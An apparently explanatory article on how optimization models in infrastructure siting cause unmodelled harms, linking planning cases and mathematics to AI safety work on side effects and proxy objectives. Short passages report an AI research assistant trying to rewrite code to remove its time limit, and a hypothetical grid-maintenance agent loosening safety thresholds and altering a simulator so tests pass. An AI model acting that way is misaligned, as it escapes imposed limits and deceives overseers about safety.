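# Side Effects of Optimization in Public Infrastructure Siting

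## How siting optimizers work and what counts as a side effect

Infrastructure siting is the choice of where to put public infrastructure such as fire stations, airports, highways, power lines and power plants. Since the 1960s, planners have used mathematical optimization to help make that choice. They describe the possible plans to a computer, specify a quantity to minimize or maximize, and run a search for the plan with the best value. The search covers far more plans than a committee could. But in several documented cases the winning plan seriously harmed people whose losses the calculation had left out, and planners had to respond with new constraints, new weights, vetoes or changes of procedure. AI safety researchers study the same problem under the name "negative side effects". It is now a practical problem for them too, because software built on machine learning and language models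 proposes sites and routes.

The *objective function* is the quantity that the optimizer minimizes or maximizes, such as total cost. When it combines several effects, each has a *weight* that sets how much it counts relative to the others. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (Quade, 1981) distinguishes objectives from constraints by whether they can be traded. It's reasonable to give up some of one objective for more of another, but nobody may trade away a constraint.

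Planners can't directly measure much of what they want, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. In Quade's example, the fire bureau of Wilmington, Delaware, wanted fewer deaths, injuries and burnt buildings. Nobody knew how the positions of fire companies affected those losses, so the analysts worked with travel times and company workloads. Quade thought choosing the right objective mattered more than finding the best plan for it, because a slightly inferior plan is only a small loss, while analysts with the wrong objective solve the wrong problem.

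### Three families of model

Facility-location models place a fixed number of stations, clinics or schools among people who have to reach them. The best known is the p-median model, which Kong, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Extended p-median problems for balancing service efficiency and equality*, credit to work by Hakimi in 1964. In the notation of Daskin (2008), in *What You Should Know About Location Modeling*, it reads

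$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j} h_i\, d_{ij}\, Y_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j Y_{ij}=1 \ \text{ for every } i,\qquad Y_{ij}\le X_j,\qquad \sum_j X_j=p,\qquad X_j,\,Y_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the demand at place $i$ (often just its population), and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from place $i$ to candidate site $j$. $X_j$ is 1 if planners build at site $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the people at $i$ use it. The constraints assign every place to exactly one facility, allow people to use only facilities that exist, and fix the number of facilities at $p$. Within these constraints, the optimizer minimizes total travel, measured in person-miles.

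If a road connects a town of 600 people to a town of 400, and there is money for one station, the formula puts it in the larger town. This holds whether the road is five miles long or fifty, because each mile the station moves toward the smaller town adds 600 person-miles and saves 400. Daskin reports Goldman's general rule for road networks without loops: if a place at the end of a branch holds at least half the demand, the single facility belongs there, regardless of distance.

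Least-cost path models deal with things that have to cross land: power lines, pipelines, roads. Analysts divide the map into cells and score each one for how undesirable it is to build there, which gives a *cost surface*. Wiedemann and Adjiashvili (2021), in *An Optimization Framework for Power Infrastructure Planning*, use cells ten metres across and compute the score $C$ of each as a weighted sum of map layers,

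$$C=\sum_{i} w_i L_i ,$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if a feature such as forest is present in the cell and 0 if it is not. The *least-cost path* is the route with the smallest sum of scores. According to Hoover, Middleton and Yaw (2019), in *CostMAP*, mapping software most often finds it with Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm works outward from the starting cell and keeps, for every cell it reaches, the cheapest total found so far. At each step it settles the unsettled cell with the lowest total, then checks whether a route through that cell makes any neighbour cheaper to reach. When it settles the destination, no cheaper route exists.

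That guarantee is exact, but only for the map layers used. Wiedemann and Adjiashvili cut the total score by more than 10% compared with earlier methods, but they calculated that score using their own weights. They acknowledge that experienced planners bring "soft criteria" that the map data lack, so their program also offers several quite different routes for people to debate.

Capacity-expansion models choose what energy plant to build, where and when, at the lowest cost for the whole system. A stripped-down version is

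$$\min_{G,\,g}\ \sum_k c_k G_k+\sum_k\sum_t o_k\, g_{k,t}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k g_{k,t}=D_t,\qquad 0\le g_{k,t}\le a_{k,t}G_k .$$

The planner chooses the capacity $G_k$ of each kind of plant in each region and its output $g_{k,t}$ in each hour. Each unit of capacity costs $c_k$ to build, and each unit of output costs $o_k$ to produce. Total output must equal demand $D_t$ in every hour, and no plant can produce more than the available share $a_{k,t}$ of its capacity. Working models are much more detailed. *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (2026), which uses the open-source model PyPSA-USA, adds constraints on storage, power flow, switching units on and off, and the minimum share of demand that renewables must meet.

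Capacity-expansion models represent local consequences only roughly. *Regional Energy Deployment System (ReEDS) Model Documentation* (Avraam, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) states that ReEDS, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's model, doesn't explicitly simulate siting or permitting. ReEDS includes estimates of available land and can apply a penalty for building fast, as a proxy for the combined limits of manufacturing, supply chains, siting and permitting. Because the penalty combines these limits, the objective function treats a county's ten-year fight against a wind farm much like a shortage of turbine blades.

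Cost-benefit analysis is the same operation on a short list. Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, officials first cut a long list of options to a few. For each survivor they estimate the benefits $B_t$ and costs $C_t$ to society in every year $t$ (over 60 years for a new road, railway or building), discount later years at a rate $r$, and compute

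$$\text{net present social value}=\sum_t \frac{B_t-C_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Then they rank the options. This is maximization by going down a list, with two differences. First, they can't choose an option that nobody listed. Quade borrows an example from the economists Sugden and Williams, in which a large road-building programme looks justified because it beats doing nothing, although half the programme might have beaten both. Second, the ranking doesn't settle the decision, because officials must still weigh effects that have no price, and who gains and who loses. *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, an article in the operations-research journal *Interfaces*, says so much judgement is still needed in public work because constraints are fuzzy and objectives are vague and multiple.

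### A route across fifteen squares

Suppose a utility wants to run a power line from west to east across land divided into fifteen squares. Its engineers score each square by how hard it is to build there. The line can pass only between squares that share a side, and a route's total score is the sum of the scores of the squares it uses, including both ends.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
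| North (hilly farmland) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle (flat ground) | 1, start | 1 | 1, homes | 1 | 1, end |
| South (marsh) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A neighbourhood stands on the middle square. People built there because the ground is flat, which is also why the square scores 1. The map has no layer for homes, so in the data this square is identical to an empty field.

The straight route costs 5 and runs through the houses. The lowest-cost route around them leaves the middle row after the second square, uses three northern squares and comes back, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10. The same detour through the marsh costs 16. The optimizer therefore picks the route through the houses, even if nobody at the utility dislikes the neighbourhood.

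Now the engineers add a layer for homes, with weight $w$. The straight route then costs $5+w$ and the detours' costs don't change, so the line moves only when $w$ is greater than 5. At a weight of 3, the straight route's cost in the model rises from 5 to 8, but the line stays where it was. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether homes affected the route just by checking that the model includes them.

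A hard constraint bars the line from the square altogether. Wiedemann and Adjiashvili do this by giving forbidden land an infinite weight in their formula. Facility-location models have a similar device for things that people need but don't want next door. *Integer programming models for the semi-obnoxious p-median problem* (2022) sets a minimum distance between each facility and the places it serves. In the grid, the constraint sends the line north for a total score of 10, just as a weight of 6 would. But the constraint and the weight can produce different routes when the facts change. Suppose a survey finds rock under the northern row, and its squares now score 20 each.

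| Treatment of the homes square | Straight | North | South | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score of its own | 5 | 10 | 16 | Straight, through the homes |
| Weight of 3 | 8 | 10 | 16 | Straight, through the homes |
| Weight of 6 | 11 | 10 | 16 | North |
| Hard constraint | not allowed | 10 | 16 | North |
| Weight of 6, rock in the north | 11 | 64 | 16 | Straight, through the homes |
| Hard constraint, rock in the north | not allowed | 64 | 16 | South |

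With the weight, the line goes back through the houses, because 11 is less than 16. With the constraint, it goes through the marsh, and it would avoid the houses however expensive the detour became. This makes a constraint both appealing and dangerous. Quade repeats a case from the literature on weapons systems in which a carelessly chosen limit on casualties led to plans that spent 100 million dollars at the margin to save one life, when the same money could have saved many more. A constraint also protects only what somebody has named. If the northern row contains a campsite with no score, the rule that protects the homes moves the line onto the people camping there.

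### What counts as a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the term into AI safety. It describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The paper says that an objective function covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else in it, and an agent may then do serious damage for even a tiny gain on its task. In the grid, the gain was five points, and one point would have been enough to produce the same result. A penalty for breaking the vase protects only the vase, and there may be too many other breakable things to list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) treats this gap as permanent,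 since any model of a complex setting leaves something out.

In siting, a *side effect* is harm that a plan does because the optimizer's specification included no reason, or too little reason, to avoid it. Including "too little" stretches the 2016 idea somewhat to cover the weight of 3.

A fair argument against using the term here is that Amodei and colleagues had in mind mainly agents that act, and thought that systems which only make recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm. Most siting optimizers only recommend; an agency has to approve the plan and a contractor has to build it. That human step is a safeguard, though probably a weaker one when the plan has a cost estimate and the objections to it don't. Newer systems are also closer to agents that act. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit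 and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. A language model that writes the siting model may also be able to edit its own constraints, which an ordinary solver cannot do.

The older economic term *externality* means an indirect effect on other people that a product's price leaves out, so that the producer's cost is lower than society's (Helbling 2010, *What Are Externalities?*). Whether a cost is an externality depends on who bears it, while whether it is a side effect depends on what the specification contained. Suppose the utility gives homes a full and fair weight and the line still passes them, because every other route would hurt more people. Unless someone compensates the residents, they suffer an externality, but the plan has no side effect in the sense used here. If an agency forgets to count damage to its own depot, that damage is a side effect but not an externality. Many siting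 disputes involve both, and Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. A weight in a model works roughly like the tax that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, which would charge polluters an amount equal to the harm they cause, except that a weight raises no money for the people it fails to protect.

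Intended harm is not a side effect. If officials run a highway through a district because they want the district gone, its destruction is part of the purpose, even if they use an optimizer and get that result by giving damage to the district a low weight. An indifferent planner and a hostile one can draw the same route, so intent has to be established from letters, minutes and testimony rather than the finished map. Harm from plain error should also be classed separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harm caused by successfully optimizing a poor criterion from harm caused by poor execution, and says investigators should trace a failure before they blame the objective. A fire-station model with a bug in its road data can put stations in the wrong places even if its objective function is perfect.

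### Four ways a community cost escapes

A real cost may be *omitted* from both the objective function and the constraints, which makes it an *unmodelled cost*. For example, an optimizer may route a power line through a neighbourhood because its map has layers for slope and marsh but none for homes. The remedy is to add the missing layer, but someone has to notice the gap first, and the optimizer's output doesn't show it.

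The cost may be *wrongly priced*, meaning that the model includes it but gives it the wrong value. A highway model, for example, values a park only at the purchase price of its land. The grid's weight of 3 is another example if the harm to residents should have a weight of 6. Values can also be too high. Hoover and colleagues point out that ordinary cost surfaces add the cost of a river crossing whenever a route enters a cell that the river touches, even if the route never crosses the river, and too high a cost in one place pushes the line towards someone else. This failure is easy to miss because the cost does appear in the model. Quade quotes a complaint by Hatry that analysts bury such value judgements in their procedures, where decision-makers seldom see them.

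The harm may be *averaged away* across people. A plan for ten fire stations might shorten the average drive but leave one valley with a half-hour wait. Daskin reports a test that placed ten facilities to serve the 500 largest counties in the contiguous United States. The p-median plan had an average distance of 134.6 miles and a worst case of 565. A p-center plan, which minimizes the worst case, reduced it to 373 miles but raised the average to 219.2. Both plans used the same correctly measured distances and differed only in how they combined them. The tradeoff can be smaller. Kong and colleagues kept the p-median objective and added a weighted penalty on the square of any distance beyond a threshold, which they set near the average. In their tests, on artificial problems and on schools and health centres in the Chinese province of Henan, distances became substantially more equal with a slight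 increase in total travel.

Last, the side effect may come from a *feedback* that the modellers hold fixed. A utility scores its map once, although its first line through a neighbourhood makes the second one cheaper to build there. Hoover and colleagues note that a pipeline likewise costs less along an existing road, where someone has already acquired the land rights and levelled the ground. Capacity-expansion models hold even larger things fixed. Avraam and colleagues report that ReEDS takes most electricity demand and all improvement in technology as inputs, so neither changes in response to what the model builds. Better weights don't fix this problem. The modellers have to work out how people and prices would respond to the plan, change the inputs and run the search again. This is also the hardest of the four causes to find by inspection, since every number in the model can be right on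 the day the planners run it.

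## Mathematical results on optimizing an incomplete objective

Planners who care about more than cost often give the optimizer several objectives. They then ask for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of plans that cannot do better on one modelled objective without doing worse on another, and debate only those plans. Documentation from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, gives the usual reason, which is that a plan off the frontier "is of no value" because another plan improves on it.

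The engineer E. Downey Brill disputed this for public planning in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). He argued that the best plan may lie off the frontier if a model leaves out something important. Suppose a county has five possible sites for a wastewater plant, and its model counts construction cost and damage to the river but not harm to neighbours. All figures are in millions of dollars, and lower is better.

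| Site | Construction | River damage | Model's total | Harm to neighbours (not modelled) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 40 | 30 | 70 | 35 | 105 |
| Riverside | 50 | 18 | 68 | 40 | 108 |
| Hilltop | 66 | 10 | 76 | 30 | 106 |
| Quarry | 53 | 21 | 74 | 5 | 79 |
| Island | 70 | 25 | 95 | 4 | 99 |

Meadow, Riverside and Hilltop make up the frontier. Quarry isn't on it, because Riverside beats it by 3 million on both modelled objectives. Yet Quarry is the best plan by 20 million, and the runner-up, Island, is off the frontier too. No matter how the analysts weight construction and river damage, the optimizer will never choose Quarry.

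Adding harm to neighbours as a third objective would put Quarry on the frontier. Adding energy use instead would help only if Quarry used less energy than Riverside. Analysts who have overlooked a harm can't know which objective to add. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, expect most models to omit at least one objective. They also warn that computing the whole frontier may be impractical with many more than two objectives.

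The argument proves that the best plan can be off the frontier, but not that it usually is. If Riverside's neighbours lost less than 11 million, Riverside would be better than Quarry. Still, the argument changes how to interpret a model's results for a plan that local people prefer. *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan* describes a model that combined five weighted objectives, including travel time, taxes and environmental impact. Its analysts calculated that the communities' plan would cost an extra $414 million in development and energy. That figure is the price of whatever the communities wanted that the model omitted, so it doesn't show that they were wrong to want it.

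### Searching among plans that are almost as good

Brill concluded that planners should use optimizers to generate alternatives. With Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins he published a way to do it in 1982, in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. They called the method Hop, Skip and Jump. It looks for *near-optimal alternatives*, plans that differ greatly from the optimum but score almost as well. For a model that minimizes cost, it works as follows:

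1. Solve the original model and record the lowest cost, $c^*$.
2. Choose an allowance $a$, and require every later plan to cost no more than $c^*+a$.
3. List the elements (sites, pipes, parcels of land) that the first plan uses. Call this list $K$.
4. Find the plan that uses those elements least, by minimizing $\sum_{k\in K} x_k$, where $x_k$ is the amount of element $k$ in the plan. Keep all the original constraints as well as the cost limit.
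5. Add the new plan's elements to $K$ and return to step 4. Stop when a run produces nothing new.

In the county's case, step 1 selects Riverside, at 68. An allowance of 10% sets the limit at 74.8, which admits Meadow and Quarry. If Meadow would share Riverside's main sewer and Quarry would need none of the same works, step 4 selects Quarry, which gives the county's officials a reason to look at it. An allowance of 5% sets the limit at 71.4, which excludes Quarry, so the officials would never consider it. Choosing the allowance is a value judgement because it caps what the county might pay to avoid a harm it hasn't yet identified.

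Brill, Chang and Hopkins tested the method on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, using a linear model with several objectives. The method produced plans that scored well on all the modelled objectives but had drastically different land-use patterns. The researchers compared these patterns by eye and with simple numerical measures. Chang and colleagues describe a land-use test of the method as hypothetical and add that the plans also differed on an issue outside the model. Brill's argument depends on differences of this kind. For a hypothetical wastewater system, Chang and colleagues generated three alternatives with a cost allowance of 10% and three with 5%.

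These tests show that such alternatives exist in some realistic models. Later work suggests they are common in energy planning. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, describe the region around the lowest cost as often very flat. There is also a good reason not to insist on the exact optimum, since the cost difference between two plans may be much smaller than the uncertainty in the model, as *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a paper on power grids, points out.

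*What is redundant and what is not?* (2022) reports that Hop, Skip and Jump repeatedly struggles to reach the most extreme plans within the cost limit, and Lombardi and colleagues call it inefficient for large models. More fundamentally, the method searches for different plans rather than plans that do less hidden harm, so someone still has to recognize the better plan, which gets harder as the list grows. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, evaluated 691 alternatives and used structured interviews with stakeholders to rank them. Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, which shares its main title with an earlier paper, cite the psychologist George Miller's work on the number seven as a reason to show decision-makers only a few plans. They also warn that analysts who pick those few by judgement may pass on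 their own preferences.

*Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) presents another approach, which avoids the long list by looking for conditions that hold in every near-optimal plan. For example, if every plan within 10% of the lowest cost crosses the same valley, the valley's residents know that no route within that budget avoids it, so they need to argue for a bigger budget or a different project.

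### How much damage an incomplete objective can do

Brill's argument doesn't say how bad the chosen plan can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about this. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that people value, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, where higher is better. Three things define the problem:

- People's true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
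- A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute. In effect, all good things draw on one limited supply. Each attribute also has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall.
- The machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes. It goes on improving the proxy until it reaches the best feasible value, or for ever if there is no best value.

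Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed supply to increase one in the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which the final state is bad as well as lopsided. For any utility level $u$, however low, optimization eventually pushes utility to $u$ or below if an attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough lower bound. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact for every $u$. Loosely, compactness means that going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, typically because of diminishing returns.

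Among the states with utility at least $u$, some state has the highest proxy score, by compactness. From that state, the machine can still raise its score by reducing an attribute the proxy omits and increasing one it includes. The new score is higher than any state with utility at least $u$ can reach, so a machine that keeps optimizing must end up with utility below $u$.

A small example shows the same mechanism with a floor on housing. A city has ten blocks of land to divide between roads, $r$, and housing, $q$, and residents' utility is $\sqrt r+\sqrt q$. It starts with two blocks of road and eight of housing, for a utility of 4.24. The planner's objective counts only roads. Converting housing to roads first raises utility, to a maximum of 4.47 at five blocks each. Utility is back to 4.24 at eight blocks of road and falls to 3.16 at ten, when no housing is left. If the law protects three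 blocks of housing, the planner stops at seven blocks of road with a utility of 4.38, which is higher than at the start even though the objective still omits housing.

Public siting meets only some of the theorem's assumptions. Its objectives are certainly incomplete, and solvers do reach the best modelled score, often with a proof that no better one exists. The assumption of a single shared supply fits less well. Leaving homes out of the model does harm only if demolishing them frees something the model rewards, such as flat land. If the cheapest route misses the neighbourhood anyway, the omission does no harm. The proof also relies on continuous trade-offs, which aren't available when there are only five sites to choose from.

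The biggest difference is that the floor in siting prevents a model from making society arbitrarily worse off, because road budgets and land are limited and the law protects some of the land. For one neighbourhood, though, the floor may be complete demolition, and the first theorem doesn't assume that floors are low. An agency that uses the same objective for every new road also moves a little closer to the floor each time, even if each road looks reasonable on its own. The theorem therefore supports setting legal floors deliberately, but it is poor evidence of how much harm any single project does.

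Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. The first is for the machine to hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. The second is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. But if the machine never wastes resources and people always put the attributes they currently care about most into the proxy, each sufficiently small step improves their lives. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

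Small steps are easy while a project is still being planned but nearly impossible once construction starts, so a planning agency would have to make its revisions between model runs. It would also have to know whose preferences to use. Combining many people's preferences is most of the problem in a siting dispute, but the theorem assumes one human with one utility function, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the case of many people to future work.

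More recent theory asks how much a designer would have to specify to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that score outcomes and not actions, as siting objectives generally do. They prove a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the designer's real preferences $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D(V\,\|\,v),\qquad D(V\,\|\,v)=V\log_2\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}.$$

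Here $V$ is the lowest acceptable performance, and $v$ is slightly above the performance to expect from optimizing an arbitrary objective. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p$, which measures attainability, is the largest of these chances. With $V=0.5$ and $v=0.01$, $D$ is about 2.3 bits, so the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits if $p$ is one in a million, and at least 2.3 bits if $p$ is 1.

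The county with five sites is close to the second case, because it can build at any of them. The bound becomes serious when a planner controls so much that its designer can't foresee which outcomes it can bring about. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains a utility's grid software and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

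Their basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is too pessimistic for siting, where one demolished street is much like another. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the bound can stay large. They also prove that optimizing an imperfect proxy can be better than not optimizing at all if the optimizer stays close enough to default behaviour. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable limit exist, but not how to find them.

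Even a small error in a proxy can lead to poor results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy gives an intermediate step one-twentieth of the reward for the final goal, and the best policy under that proxy is to stay at the intermediate step forever. A model that chooses sites once can't collect rewards repeatedly in this way, but an agency perhaps could if it earns credit for response times in every budget round, whatever happens to fire deaths.

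### Weights, hard constraints and strict priorities

Once planners know about a harm, they have to decide how to represent it in the model. Suppose a highway has three possible routes, all on the Pareto frontier.

| Route | Cost, $ million | Homes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 100 |
| Partial detour | 16 | 45 |
| Full detour | 20 | 0 |

Minimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a plan on the frontier of the modelled objectives, but it can't always reach every plan there. With a weight of $w$ million dollars per home, the partial detour beats the straight route only if $w$ is above 0.109, and beats the full detour only if $w$ is below 0.089. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects the partial detour. If routes could be mixed in any proportion, this wouldn't matter, because a mixture of 40% straight route and 60% full detour would cost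 16 million dollars and take only 40 homes. Gaps like this can appear whenever the choices are all-or-nothing, as they are for most sites and routes.

If the agency minimizes cost under a hard constraint of at most 50 lost homes, it chooses the partial detour. *Multicriteria Optimization* (1979) proves more generally that every plan on the frontier is the solution to some problem that sets limits on the objectives, even when plans cannot be blended. The limit also holds if costs change, as with the power line routed around homes.

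Every constraint that affects the result implies a price. The limit of 50 makes the agency spend 6 million dollars to save 55 homes, about 109,000 dollars each, but not the further 4 million that would save the other 45, about 89,000 dollars each. An agency that valued every home equally would not make both choices. They might still make sense together if losing 100 homes would force a school or a shopping street to close and losing 45 wouldn't, but not if 50 was just a round number. In linear models the solver reports such prices as *dual values*, the change in the objective when a limit moves by one unit. *Tradeoff Information in Interactive Multiobjective Linear Programming Methods* (Kok) extends two interactive planning methods to use them. Checking these prices takes little work and shows a judgement that the constraint would otherwise hide.

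Under a strict priority ordering, the optimizer first makes the top objective as good as possible and uses the next one only to break ties. If homes come first, the agency takes the full detour, even at a cost of $20 billion. If cost comes first, it takes the straight route, even if the full detour costs only one dollar more. Exact ties are rare in detailed models, so the lower objectives rarely affect the choice. Planners can soften the ordering by allowing a small loss on the top objective before optimizing the next. The cost allowance in Hop, Skip and Jump does the same thing.

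Constraints can also leave no feasible plan. In the fifteen-square grid of the previous section, a utility that bans its power line from homes, farmland and marsh has no route from west to east. Chang and colleagues mention that Hopkins had this problem when he generated land-use plans at random, because few of them satisfied all the constraints. Even when a feasible plan exists, a model may have so many constraints that they alone determine the result, a complaint that Willis and Petraglia quote from work on farm models. When no plan is feasible, someone has to relax a constraint, and the agency discovers its real priorities late and probably under pressure. It would do better to write down in advance which constraints may be relaxed, and in what order.

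### Penalties for changing the world

All these devices require planners to name the harm. Some AI safety researchers have tried to do without the list by penalizing change in general. In the notation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent that takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

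where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Relative reachability measures lost options. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. The penalty is the average loss over all possible states $z$:

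$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big).$$

Breaking a vase makes every state in which it is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. It penalizes an action by the total amount it changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing. In small simulated grids, five randomly generated goals were enough for the agent to avoid a side effect that nobody had described to it. But if the penalty was too strong, the agent never finished its task.

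The choice of baseline causes problems even in toy environments. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, it takes a dish off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, but it can miss delayed harm unless the agent also forecasts each action's consequences.

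All three problems have counterparts in construction. A planner that measured change from the starting state would have a reason to stop a district from growing. A planner that compared the world with one in which it never acted could build a flood barrier that saved a village, then reduce its penalty by clearing the village. Step-by-step comparison, though it seems more sensible, can miss losses that occur before construction. An agency may announce a road corridor years before it builds, and shops and families may leave in the meantime. When construction begins, the baseline already includes their absence.

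The larger difficulty is that a construction project is supposed to change the world permanently. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an omelette, which a rule against irreversible change would forbid because making it requires breaking eggs. They address this by setting $\beta$ so that the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

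For a large project there may be no such $\beta$. Suppose a highway is worth 100 on the straight route and 95 on a detour. Either route changes the world by 50 units, as intended, and side effects add 10 units on the straight route and 2 on the detour. If each unit of change is penalized by $\beta$, the routes score $100-60\beta$ and $95-52\beta$, and doing nothing scores zero. The planner therefore takes the detour if $\beta$ is between 0.63 and 1.83. If the intended change is 200 units instead, the detour still beats the straight route only when $\beta$ is above 0.63, but doing nothing beats the detour once $\beta$ is above 0.47. Any penalty strong enough to protect the neighbourhood on the straight route therefore also stops the highway from being built.

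An agency could avoid this by measuring change from a world in which the highway already exists, so that only the side effects count. But that baseline must include a route for the highway, and choosing the route was the planner's task. The agency could use the least harmful route it can think of, but it would then need to define harm again. Both penalties also measure what the agent can still do, rather than what residents can. If the state description records only buildings, demolishing a street that the agency could rebuild incurs only a small penalty, even though the people who lived there have gone.

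*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation also lacks a principled way to choose the strength of the penalty and a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The paper adjusts the penalty as results come in, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This suits software that makes thousands of small decisions, but a region that builds one airport in a generation makes too few decisions for a long-run average to be useful.

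## Case record: fire company closings in New York City in the 1970s

New York's fire service is one place to look for evidence of how much harm an incomplete objective has done in a real city, which theorems can't show. In the 1970s the city used mathematical models to help decide which fire companies to disband or move, while fires were destroying much of the South Bronx. The modellers and their critics have argued since then about whether the closings made the fires worse.

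A fire company is a vehicle and its crew. Engine companies pump water, and ladder companies break into buildings and rescue people. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration brought in RAND, a Californian research organization known for military work, and the two formed the New York City-Rand Institute. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the problem facing the institute's fire project, on which Kolesar worked. Alarms had almost doubled, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources had hardly grown. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour.

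### What the modellers built

The team began with a simulation that Carter and Ignall designed to compare ways of placing and dispatching companies (*A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, 1970). According to Walker's *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (1975), the program took a stream of alarms, sent out companies by the department's rules, kept each company busy for a set time and recorded every response time. It assumed that a late arrival didn't make a fire take longer to put out. The simulation could therefore show that a policy delayed the engines, but not how much damage the delay caused.

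Running it took a lot of data and expertise, so the team looked for something simpler. Kolesar and his colleague Edward Blum published the result in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973). In Walker's notation, the average distance $D$ from an alarm to the nearest available company is

$$D=k\sqrt{\frac{A}{M-b}},$$

where $A$ is the district's area in square miles, $M$ is the number of companies stationed there, and $b$ is the average number that are busy. To get $b$, analysts multiply the number of alarms per hour by the company-hours of work per alarm. Each available company has an average of $A/(M-b)$ square miles to cover, and distance grows with the square root of area. For fire companies $k$ is about 0.55.

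Suppose two districts each cover four square miles and have ten companies, but one has six times as many alarms as the other. The city closes one company in each.

| District | Busy on average | Distance with ten companies | Distance with nine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 0.37 miles | 0.39 miles | 6% |
| Busy | 6 | 0.55 miles | 0.64 miles | 15% |

Closing a company doesn't reduce the number of alarms, so the busy district goes from four available companies to three, while the quiet one goes from nine to eight. With Walker's typical figures for travel speed, the closing adds about two seconds to an average response in the quiet district and nine in the busy one. Since the busy district has six times as many alarms, its total extra travel time is about 22 times that of the quiet district.

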